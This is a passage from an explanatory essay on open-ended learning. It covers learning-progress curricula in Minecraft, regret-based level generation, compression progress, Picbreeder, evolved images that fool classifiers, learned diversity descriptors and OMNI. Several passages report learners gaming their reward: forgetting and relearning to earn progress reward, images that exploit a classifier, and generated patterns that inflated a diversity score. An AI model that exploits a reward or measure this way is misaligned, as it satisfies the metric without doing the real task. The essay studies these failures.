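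In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent explored a grid world, half of which was noise. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the learnable half was 7.11 with a reward for surprise, 2.94 with Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for progress, and 2.35 with random exploration. A small grid favours random exploration because the agent will see all of it anyway, but the result still shows that rewarding a noisy estimate of progress can work worse than exploring at random.

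A learner can also exploit a progress reward by forgetting and relearning. Suppose its error goes from 5 to 3, back to 5, and down to 3 again. If the program rewards improvements and ignores losses, the learner earns 2 twice, although it ends up only 2 better off. Mittal and Gupta prove that charging for losses closes this loophole. Let $e_t$ be the learner's error after step $t$ on a fixed test that it cannot choose or inspect. If the reward at each step is the signed fall in that error, the intermediate terms cancel:

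$$(e_0-e_1)+(e_1-e_2)+\dots+(e_{T-1}-e_T)=e_0-e_T.$$

The total reward then equals the real improvement, whatever happened in between, but the proof requires a fixed test. When Mittal and Gupta instead scored progress on the material the learner was currently training on, the measure overstated real progress about 40-fold. The fixed test guarantees against cheating, but someone has to decide what goes into it, a choice that progress measures seemed to have removed.

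### A curriculum from two running averages

The 2017 curiosity paper dismissed learning progress because nobody knew a feasible way to compute it. It is much easier to compute when the learner has a list of tasks and either succeeds or fails at each. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) used learning progress to choose tasks for an agent in the video game Minecraft. In each task, the agent had five minutes to obtain a specified item from a list of 107, ranging from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require others first. The agent can't make a stone pickaxe, for instance, until it can gather wood and stone.

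For each task, the program keeps a fast running average of the success rate, which responds quickly to recent attempts, and a slow one, which it gets by smoothing the fast one again. Learning progress is the difference between them. The three tasks below might come from partway through training (besides the 107 items, the researchers had accidentally included six that the agent could never obtain):

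| Task | Fast average | Slow average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect dirt (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Obtain an impossible item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a stone pickaxe (improving) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The curriculum gives most of the practice to the pickaxe. Once the agent has mastered it, the slow average catches up, the difference falls to zero, and the curriculum shifts practice to other tasks.

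Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the agent to learn many items passably, not a few perfectly, so they stretched the scale at the low end before taking the difference. Their function is

$$f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1(1-2p)}.$$

The program converts the pickaxe's rise from 0.10 to 0.20 into a rise from 0.50 to 0.69. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would become a rise of only 0.02, about an eighth as much. The program then puts about 90% of its sampling weight on roughly the top fifth of tasks (the top tenth, according to an appendix).

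The difference is also zero for a learnable task at which the agent has never succeeded, so the curriculum can't find such a task by itself. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore added a bonus for collecting any item on the list, whichever one the agent had been told to get. With tasks chosen evenly and no bonus, the agent learned 17 of the 107 items, counting an item as learned at a success rate of 5%. A fixed bonus raised this to 43, and a bonus that stopped for items the agent could already get raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82, so most of the gain came from the bonus. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

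Measuring only improvement made training unstable. As the agent got better at finding saplings, the curriculum assigned them more often, which kept the agent on the surface. It improved at other surface tasks too, but forgot how to mine. Only 24 of the items are on the surface, so the number it could obtain collapsed, and it recovered only when the curriculum detected improvement in mining again. Kanitscheider and colleagues fixed this by using the absolute difference, so that a fall in an item's success rate increases practice as much as an equal rise. Used as a reward, this measure would encourage the agent to forget. It is safe here because the agent is rewarded for obtaining items, and the difference only determines which item it must look for.

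### Regret

Regret measures how much better the learner could do on a task. It is the return (total reward) the best possible agent would earn, minus the return the current learner earns. A mastered maze has no regret, and neither does an impossible one, because the best possible agent fails there too. If the learner solves a maze 30% of the time and a perfect agent would always solve it, the regret is 0.7.

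Regret became popular in environment design, where a program generates the levels on which an agent trains. Earlier generators earned reward when the agent failed, and often produced unsolvable levels. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent as a stand-in for perfect play and rewards the generator for levels on which the second agent does better than the learner. Later methods need no second agent. Prioritised Level Replay generates levels at random and replays those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also slightly alters these levels to make new ones.

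These later methods have to estimate regret from the learner's own results, because the return a perfect agent would get is unknown. One estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return the learner has ever had on a level minus the return it now predicts. Another, positive value loss, is the average amount by which results exceed the learner's predictions, with shortfalls counted as zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what these estimates track. They took an agent trained with Prioritised Level Replay in a simulated robot-navigation task and tested it on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They defined a level's learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves.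 MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. In the abstract, they claim more broadly that the usual estimates track success rather than regret. The detailed evidence comes from only one agent in one environment, but it explains why such methods waste practice on levels the agent can already solve.

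Their alternative is to test the agent on thousands of random levels, keep those with the highest $p(1-p)$, and train on a mixture of these and fresh random levels. In three of their four test domains, agents trained this way did better on their own worst levels than agents trained with the regret estimates. In the fourth, where several robots navigate at once, they did better on both a hand-designed set of levels and a random one. In the navigation task, a close equivalent of true regret, which required knowing in advance which levels were solvable, did about as well as learnability. The fault therefore seems to lie in the estimates rather than in the idea of regret. Positive value loss is still used, for instance in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

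A rule based on the success rate can keep rating a task as learnable after the agent has mastered it. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which a Minecraft agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent has a success rate of 0.2. The task's learnability stays at 0.16, while the agent's learning progress falls to zero. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks without chance events, which excludes most housework. Even so, rewards based on the solve rate are now also used to train language models that write their own training problems.

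### Predicting progress before paying for it

With all these measures, the robot finds out how much a task teaches only after practising it, and it can't try every task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a useful criterion has to predict progress before the learner practises. They consider training a second model to make the prediction, but the correct prediction changes as the learner improves, each training example may require a whole training run, and it is hard to tell which piece of data caused an improvement. So they ask whether past progress on an object gives any information about future progress on it, whatever the object is.

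They encode what the learner already knows, together with the new object, as a string of bits $x$. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $r$ steps of computation. They call the plot of $K^r(x)$ against $r$ a complexity-runtime profile. For a 1,000-bit string, the quickest program contains the string and prints it, so the profile starts at about 1,000. With more time, a program might exploit a repeated pattern and need only 600 bits, and with far more time another might calculate the whole string from a 250-bit rule. They count each drop as a breakthrough, and an object as interesting if its profile is likely to drop again.

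To calculate that likelihood, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a related profile in which the learner tries ever more complex explanations. Let $\hat m$ be the complexity, in bits, of the explanation that brought the last breakthrough, and $t$ the complexity the search has reached. The gap $t-\hat m$ is the stagnation length. If $\hat n$ is the length of the string, the chance of any further breakthrough is

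$$2^{-(t-\hat m)+O(\log \hat n)}.$$

If we ignore the correction term, each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance, so a gap of 3 bits leaves a chance of about one in eight, and 10 bits about one in a thousand. Expected future progress falls at the same rate. The correction grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so the formula is not very informative for short gaps in long strings.

The result also depends on a prior, an assumption about which strings the world tends to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, which they explain by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. Under the Length Prior, the monkey types the string itself, so short strings are likely. Under the Algorithmic Prior, it types a program that prints the string, so strings with simple explanations are likely. The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

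Expected progress is much greater under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Suppose the best description so far is 20 bits longer than the complexity $t$ that the search has reached. After a long stagnation, another breakthrough is then about 19 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior, and it should save about 10 bits instead of 2, so expected progress is about 95 times as great. Under the Speed Prior, expected progress is almost zero, because a better explanation would probably have turned up already.

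These results measure stagnation in bits. Converting bits to running time requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no physical learner could wait that long. Herrmann and Schmidhuber looked for the same pattern in three simple computing systems, running every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs in 2-Tag, a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in Rule 110, which updates a row of cells, and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language called BF. In all three, the longer an output had gone without a shorter program for it being found, the less it could still be compressed, on average. The Speed Prior gave less pessimistic estimates than the theory predicts, especially in Rule 110. The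 experiments show that the pattern holds at realistic running times, but they covered only tiny programs and did not involve a robot or neural network that learns.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber advise working on whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. They contrast this with the rule used by Kanitscheider and colleagues, who go by the size of recent progress. The two rules are more similar than this contrast suggests, because the gap between the fast and slow averages that Kanitscheider and colleagues use also closes once improvement stops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect their own rule to give too little weight to a long record of progress in subjects such as weather or biology, where one discovery tends to lead to another.

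### Learnable but trivial

Many researchers now ask a language model which tasks are interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice, but doubt how well it will continue to work. A language model predicts what a person would want to learn next, but a machine that learns differently and has different prior knowledge may not learn from the same tasks. For example, a robot may still be learning about friction when it pushes a cup across a table for the thousandth time, long after a person would have stopped learning anything. Current language models also cannot inspect their own workings to identify where they would improve next.

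This is a good argument about what a machine can learn from, but it doesn't show what is worth learning. The main objection to progress measures is that trivial tasks, such as the household robot's endless fork patterns, are learnable too. Zhang and colleagues found that dull tasks distracted an agent guided by learning progress alone.

Compression progress offers a partial answer. A good enough compressor would learn the general rule for placing cutlery, after which the next pattern would save hardly any bits. Schmidhuber also expects a curious learner to drop a subject when it can make progress more easily elsewhere. This deals with repetition, but not with a subject that is both deep and useless, such as an endless theory of fork patterns in which every theorem leads to another.

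A broader defence of curiosity is that it helps the learner later. Oudeyer and colleagues regard play as a way to acquire skills for unforeseen challenges. Schmidhuber says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity should help them do so when outside rewards are rare. He acknowledges that this assumes a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks. The assumption is plausible for a learner with unlimited time, but a robot that spends the afternoon experimenting with forks has less time to cook dinner, even if it learns something about friction.

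The success of curious agents in games is weaker support than it looks. Burda and colleagues suggest that these agents scored well because game designers arrange levels to lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring, and curious agents could do worse than random ones. Similarly, Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent could not waste time on pointless items, because people had chosen the items on its list. People don't arrange kitchens this way, so the next thing a robot can learn there may not be the next thing its owners need.

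## Picbreeder and learned diversity measures, where people judge

Letting people choose is a more direct way to find out what they consider worth pursuing. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, did this with pictures and set no goal. Visitors bred images much as people breed dogs, by picking the ones they liked and letting the program produce offspring from them.

### Breeding pictures

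Visitors to Picbreeder saw 15 images and selected one or more as parents, which the program altered and mixed to make the next generation (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). When visitors were happy with an image, they published it. Anyone else could then branch it, which means starting a new line of breeding from a copy. The original stayed on the site, so two visitors could take the same image in different directions.

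Each image has its own small neural network, which computes every pixel's colour from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Some neurons compute bell curves, which make patterns symmetrical, and some compute sine waves, which make them repeat. NEAT, the evolutionary method behind the maze robots, alters the networks and gradually enlarges them. When selection is random, the networks draw tidy patterns that don't look like anything, so the recognisable images depended on the visitors' choices.

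Branching was a way to deal with user fatigue. People who breed images alone usually give up after 10 to 20 generations, often before they have found anything good. On Picbreeder, the average published image had gone through about 20 generations in its own session but 151 in total, because it built on nearly ten earlier sessions. By August 2010 the site had over 7,500 published images, 827 of them by the researchers, and visitors had made more than 155,000 selections. In a later talk, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

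Visitors could also rate images, and Secretan and colleagues counted 763 as top-rated. These had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image (0.37 compared with 0.09), so popularity was a useful guide to where to branch. But most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, so keeping only top-rated images would have discarded the parents of most later ones.

### Trying to find the skull again

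One of Picbreeder's best-known images is a skull. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces its ancestry through 74 generations, including images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The visitors who chose those images liked them for their own sake and could not have known that a skull would follow.

Woolley and Stanley then tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again, this time by aiming at them. They kept NEAT and the same kind of network but replaced the visitors with a formula that scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target. They also enlarged the population from 15 to 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations. Each target had 20 runs:

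| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Mean generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the formula was at fault by giving the search the right network structure for the simplest target. The search then only had to find five connection weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better formula would make matters worse. Roughly the first seven generations in the eye's original ancestry look nothing like an eye, so a formula that measures resemblance more accurately would score them lower. The deceptive maze poses the same difficulty, because the route to the exit first leads away from it.

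The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the search has to reproduce one particular skull, while Picbreeder's visitors found it once and would have been just as happy with another striking image. Woolley and Stanley accept much of this. They say a person starting from scratch would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again, and they suggest that the site's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images.

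But effort alone can't explain the failures. A full run examined 150 × 30,000 = 4.5 million candidates. Secretan and colleagues put the work behind the site's published images at over 140,000 generations of 15 images each, or about 2.1 million images. A single failed search for the skull examined about twice as many images as it took to produce Picbreeder's whole published collection. The experiment shows that resemblance to a goal can be a very poor guide to what is worth keeping on the way there. It doesn't show that people are better than a formula at reaching a chosen image, since nobody on Picbreeder had chosen the skull in advance.

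### The same skull with different insides

Even in the successful runs, the new networks for the simple pattern and the crescent had about four to five times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the formula rewards any small patch that brings the image closer to the target, so the network accumulates patches.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked more closely inside the networks. They rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computed, then gave a second network the same layout with random weights. They trained the second network to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The skull it produced looks identical to the original.

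Because these networks draw pictures, people can also view each neuron's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, most neurons show irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the face match only in the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, one weight in the original changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while similar changes in the copy smeared the whole face.

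This matters for open-ended search because later artefacts are built from earlier ones. A visitor who branches the Picbreeder skull will see other plausible faces among its offspring, while one who branched the copy would mostly see damaged skulls. Visitors never saw the networks, but by choosing offspring that changed in sensible ways, they may have favoured networks that were easy to build on.

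That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The two skulls differ in what guided the search (people or a fixed target), what set the weights (evolution or gradient descent), and whether the network grew from a small one. Woolley and Stanley's experiment is a better test of what a fixed target does because it used NEAT both times, but it measured only network size. Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper in a toy domain, and they don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training. They suspect that large models have the same hidden disorder, which would make them worse at extending what they have learned.

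### A classifier in the people's place

Picbreeder needed a person to make every selection. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the Innovation Engine, an algorithm that uses a neural network trained to recognise images to make the selections instead. Novelty search on raw pixels would produce endless static, because every pattern of static is new. With a network that distinguishes churches from mosques, the search could instead reward new kinds of image. They eventually wanted such a system to keep producing interesting results in any field.

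*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used a form of MAP-Elites with one cell for each category in an image classifier. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An image's score in each category was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged there. Suppose the best starfish so far scores 0.40 and the best baseball 0.70. A new image that scores 0.45 as a starfish and 0.20 as a baseball replaces the image in the starfish cell but not the one in the baseball cell.

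Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, and they knew such pictures were possible because they used the same kind of image-drawing network as Picbreeder. After 5,000 generations the classifier's median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. Its confidence was over 99.99% for many images that no person would have recognised. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The evolved images contained the details that separate one category from the others, and the classifier didn't require the rest of the object. Repeating a detail often raised its confidence further.

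This is Goodhart's law in its extremal form. The classifier had learned to sort photographs into categories, so its confidence meant little for images unlike any photograph. The search produced such images because they scored highly.

Two repairs had mixed results. When the scores of three different classifiers were averaged, images still scored at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. Retraining the ImageNet classifier to put such images in a category of their own worked much better, cutting the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. But when Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained ImageNet classifier 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the new category. It had partly learned to reject the style of drawing, even in pictures that people had chosen and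 named.

The search did produce some interesting images. Some, including a matchstick and a pair of sunglasses, look like their category once a viewer knows its name. The researchers entered images in a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. However, the jury assessed whether the pictures worked as art, which the classifier had never measured.

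More recent models can describe a picture and give reasons for liking it. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and used such models in place of human visitors. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. In each session, the model chose an image to branch or started from scratch, picked parents for 20 generations, and published a result with a title. Other copies of the model rated the images. At first, the model decided when to publish, but it published quickly and stopped, so the researchers fixed the session length.

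After 2,000 sessions, Earle and colleagues compared the model's archive with the human one. They measured how much the images varied in appearance and, using one-sentence captions, in meaning. The human archive scored 0.681 for appearance and 0.730 for meaning. The model's archive scored 0.614 and 0.696, hardly better than the 0.612 and 0.692 of a program that chose at random. The model's images came closer than the random program's to depicting common objects, so its choices had some effect. But it kept branching from the same few images and publishing dozens of slight variations, which the researchers call "stubborn favoritism". The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse.

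People also took larger steps than the model. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

Giving the model different personalities raised the diversity scores. With ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One, whose instructions mentioned the red of terracotta, published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the score for appearance rose to 0.665, and the score for meaning reached 0.734, slightly above the human archive. But 10% to 20% of those images were dense, uninterpretable patterns that were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues compare them to the images that fooled classifiers. The patterns probably raised the score for meaning because the captioning model described them in many different ways,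 so the measure meant to check the judge was itself vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

### Learning what people count as different

People can also help a search without guiding every step. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask people only which artefacts are alike. A program learns a behaviour descriptor from the answers, and an ordinary MAP-Elites search then uses it. The programmer doesn't have to choose the descriptor, and unlike AURORA's, it is based on differences that people notice.

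In the household robot example, the program first turns each recording of the robot into a long list of features, then reduces the list to a few numbers. At first this reduction is arbitrary. A person watches three recordings and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. Suppose the first shows a table laid for two, the second shows the same table with one fork moved by a centimetre, and the third shows the robot washing up. The person picks the second.

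The program then adjusts the reduction so that its distances agree with the answer. It does this by lowering the triplet loss,

$$L=\max\big(0,\ m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the descriptors of the three recordings, $D$ is the distance between two of them, and $m$ is a margin that the programmer chooses. The person has said that the second recording is the closer one. Let the margin be 1. If the program currently places the moved fork at a distance of 3 and the washing-up at a distance of 2, the loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If training brings the distances to 1 and 1.5, the order is right but the loss is still 0.5, because the gap is smaller than the margin. At distances of 1 and 4 the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and this answer demands no further change.

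If the people answering see a fork's position as trivial, then after enough such answers, tables that differ only in that position end up close together, often in the same cell of the grid, which keeps only one of them. The search then no longer gains anything by moving forks.

As with AURORA, a descriptor learned only from early, random behaviour soon goes out of date. If the robot has only dropped cutlery so far, people have only compared ways of dropping cutlery, and the descriptor can learn little from that about how cooking differs from cleaning. So as the search fills its archive, Ding and colleagues draw new triples from it, ask people to judge them, retrain the descriptor and restart the search from the current artefacts.

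They tested the method on a robot arm that had to reach as many points as possible, and on a robot in a deceptive maze. Both tasks have a natural true measure of difference, the position of the arm's tip or of the robot. The scores below add up the quality of the best artefact in every cell of a grid based on that measure, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Found" counts everything the search came across, and "kept" counts only what remained in its final archive.

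| Descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True measure | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from answers, with retraining | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Learned from answers once, at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best AURORA variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

On the arm, the method found nearly as much as a search given the true measure, and almost all of its advantage over AURORA came from retraining. In the maze it was only two points ahead of AURORA. The archives are less impressive, which matters to an owner who wants a collection, because they can choose only from what the search kept. With the learned descriptor, the maze search found good solutions all over the maze but discarded many of them as duplicates, so its final archive was slightly worse than AURORA's.

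In both experiments, a program rather than a person answered every question by comparing true positions, and the same positions determined the scores. The results therefore show that the method can recover a known measure from consistent answers about similarity. Neither experiment tested what happens when people hesitate, contradict themselves or notice different things.

In a third experiment, Ding and colleagues searched for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Here too, a model replaced people in answering the questions during the search. This model, DreamSim, had been trained on human judgements of similarity. The baseline generated the same number of images at random and kept those that best matched the text. The search scored higher for variety than the baseline (0.517 against 0.405), but this is weak evidence by itself because DreamSim was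 also used to measure variety.

At the end of the study, 50 raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared the two sets of images without knowing which method had produced each. For prompts about a single subject, such as a bear in a national park, they preferred the new method's images in 58.4% of judgements and the baseline's in 31.9%, and were undecided in the rest. Asked which set was more varied, they chose the new method in 66.7% of judgements and the baseline in 24.8%. For prompts that combine two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they judged the new method more accurate in 52.8% and the baseline in 40.6%. These results are the study's best evidence that the descriptor captured something people notice.

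Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed a similar method independently. They ask which two of three artefacts are most alike and which two are most different. That question has six possible answers instead of two, so each answer can carry more information. Their loss also treats an answer as a matter of probability. If $s_{12}$ is the similarity that the model assigns to the first two artefacts, and $s_{13}$ the similarity of the first and third, the predicted chance that a person calls the first pair more alike is

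$$P=\frac{e^{\lambda s_{12}}}{e^{\lambda s_{12}}+e^{\lambda s_{13}}},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes them. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 and $\lambda=2$, the chance is about 73%. Training raises the probability of the answers that people give. Wang and colleagues report that this worked better than the triplet loss on simulated walking robots, but a program gave the answers in their experiments as well.

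### Which people, and how much work

Both methods learn a single descriptor for everyone. Suppose 60% of the people in a household say that recording 2 is closer to recording 1, and 40% say that recording 3 is. Let $\delta$ be how much further away the program places recording 3 than recording 2. With a margin of 1, the average triplet loss is

$$0.6\max(0,1-\delta)+0.4\max(0,1+\delta).$$

This is 1 when $\delta=0$, falls to 0.8 when $\delta=1$, and rises to 1.2 when $\delta=2$. The minimum is at $\delta=1$, the full margin, which would also minimize the loss if the household were unanimous. For this triple, then, the gap learned with the triplet loss doesn't reflect the minority's answers at all. Wang and colleagues' loss is lowest when the model predicts the majority's answer with a probability of 60%, so it does record the disagreement, but the search still gets only one map of what counts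 as different.

This can remove something a particular person needs. Most of the household may think two ways of putting away the plates are the same, while a wheelchair user sees that only one leaves the plates within reach. If the descriptor follows the majority, the two arrangements share a cell, and the robot keeps whichever scores higher on quality. Variety can serve individual tastes better than training on average preferences does, as Ding and colleagues hope, but only along the differences that the average judge noticed.

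Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, start from the view that no single measure of interesting diversity is right for every observer. They explored patterns in a continuous version of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. Without human help, their program learns a branching set of descriptors, each for a different family of patterns. A user then indicates which families to explore further. A little feedback was enough to steer the search towards a user's preferences. The user was again simulated, but a second user with other tastes could steer the same system towards different patterns.

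Picbreeder let each visitor take a branch in any direction, so it did not need to average people's choices. Secretan and colleagues contrast it with the Living Image Project, a website where the public voted on which images would breed and each new generation required 300 votes. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had reached only 25 generations, and voters with different aims could not coordinate. On Picbreeder, one person could complete 25 generations in one sitting.

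Branching let everyone influence the collection, but a few users had far more influence than the rest. The ten most active, about 2% of registered users, published more than half of the top-rated images, and one person published over 2,500 images, about a third of the whole collection. Images received only 1.37 ratings each on average. Picbreeder's record of what is interesting therefore largely reflects what a few enthusiasts enjoyed. This does little harm on a picture website, where anyone who dislikes the results can start a new branch. But in a household with one robot, the person with the most spare time would end up deciding what it learns.

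Judging also takes a lot of people's time. Most visitors to Picbreeder only looked, and those who took part did so for fun. It is harder to make judging videos of a robot moving plates fun. Wang and colleagues trained their descriptors on 25,000 triples of recordings. At ten seconds per triple, a person would need about 69 hours to judge them all, not counting any further questions as the search progressed. Ding and colleagues found that more answers gave better results on the arm, and that a descriptor's accuracy in predicting answers left out of its training was a good sign of how well the search would do. Designers could use that accuracy to decide when to stop collecting answers.

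A preference model such as DreamSim saves this labour by reusing judgements that people have already made. But Ding and colleagues retrain their descriptor because early judgements may not fit what the search finds later, whereas DreamSim's judgements stay fixed. If the search reaches images unlike those that people originally compared, DreamSim will still score them, just as the ImageNet classifier labelled an orange and blue image a starfish.

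## OMNI, where a language model judges what people would find interesting

DreamSim learned from people's judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. A language model learns from a much broader record, because people often write about what they find fascinating or tedious. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") on the idea that such a model could judge what is interesting for almost any learner. Someone still has to write the model's instructions, but nobody has to judge artefacts or write a formula for difference.

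### How OMNI picks the next task

At regular intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and measures learning progress in nearly the same way as Kanitscheider and colleagues did in Minecraft. The main change is that it corrects for luck. If random actions complete a task 20% of the time and the agent completes it 60% of the time, the program records a success rate of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Tasks with more learning progress get larger weights, which determine how often the agent practises them.

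The program then uses a language model to sort the tasks into interesting and dull. It starts a list of interesting tasks with the one at which the agent succeeds most often, tells the model that the agent does this task well, and asks which of the others are interesting. If the first task is collecting wood, the model marks collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood as dull, and the program sets these aside. The program then adds the remaining task with the highest success rate, perhaps placing a table, to the list and asks again, until it has sorted every task. Each answer therefore depends on which tasks the model has been told the agent does well.

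Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every dull task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. For the household robot, the calculation might look like this:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Model's answer | Weight after the filter | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay the forks in a new pattern | 0.60 | dull | 0.0006 | 0.15% |
| Load the dishwasher | 0.35 | interesting | 0.35 | 87.4% |
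| Make soup | 0.05 | interesting | 0.05 | 12.5% |

The last column shows each filtered weight divided by the sum of the filtered weights, 0.4006. With learning progress alone, the robot would have spent 60% of its practice on forks. With the filter, it practises them about once in 670 attempts, so the model can almost exclude a task from practice.

People use the prompt to tell the model what they want. In the first experiment, the prompt describes a player who wants to "learn as many different skills as possible". In a later prompt, interesting tasks should be "novel, diverse and at least worth learning". Neither prompt specifies what the skills are for or who should find them worth learning, so the model has to fill that in from its training.

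### Results in three small worlds

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. They removed the survival parts of the game and counted the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They then added 90 dull tasks, which were repeats such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones, which the program always recorded as failures. If an agent chooses evenly among all the tasks, 91% of its attempts go to impossible ones.

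The second world, BabyAI, is a grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks are chains of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The third is a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Each method had 10 runs in each world. The table shows the median number of tasks learned. A task counts as learned if its success rate is at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or above 60% in the kitchen.

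| Method | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing evenly | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the dull tasks than agents trained with learning progress (about 68 compared with 46), although the OMNI agents hardly ever practised them. That makes sense, because an agent that has learned to find iron can usually find it again.

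To see how much better a perfect judge would do, Zhang and colleagues wrote one by hand, called an oracle. In Crafter, the oracle gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to everything else. In BabyAI, it counted only tasks with a single instruction as interesting. OMNI did almost exactly as well as the oracle in both.

### Agreement with the researchers' definition

In the OMNI experiments, Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were dull and wrote that decision as a program, the oracle. A near-match with the oracle therefore shows that the language model applied their definition. This is narrower than their conclusion that language models can capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

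The researchers also showed the model what to count as uninteresting. The Crafter prompt, given to GPT-3, contains three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. The other two do the same for iron pickaxes and for placing stones. GPT-3 therefore only had to extend this pattern. The BabyAI prompt goes further and states that recombinations of known tasks are not interesting.

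A second Crafter experiment is a better test because it added a kind of dull task that the examples don't include, compounds such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. OMNI learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks in this shorter experiment, the same as the oracle, while an agent guided by learning progress alone learned 9. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which turned each task description into a list of numbers and treated descriptions with similar numbers as the same kind of task. It matched OMNI when the only dull tasks were repeats, but did significantly worse with compounds. "Collect wood and stone" is a longer sentence than "collect wood", so the simpler method treats it as new, even though an agent that can collect each separately has little left to learn. This result is evidence that a language model can do more than a programmed measure of difference.

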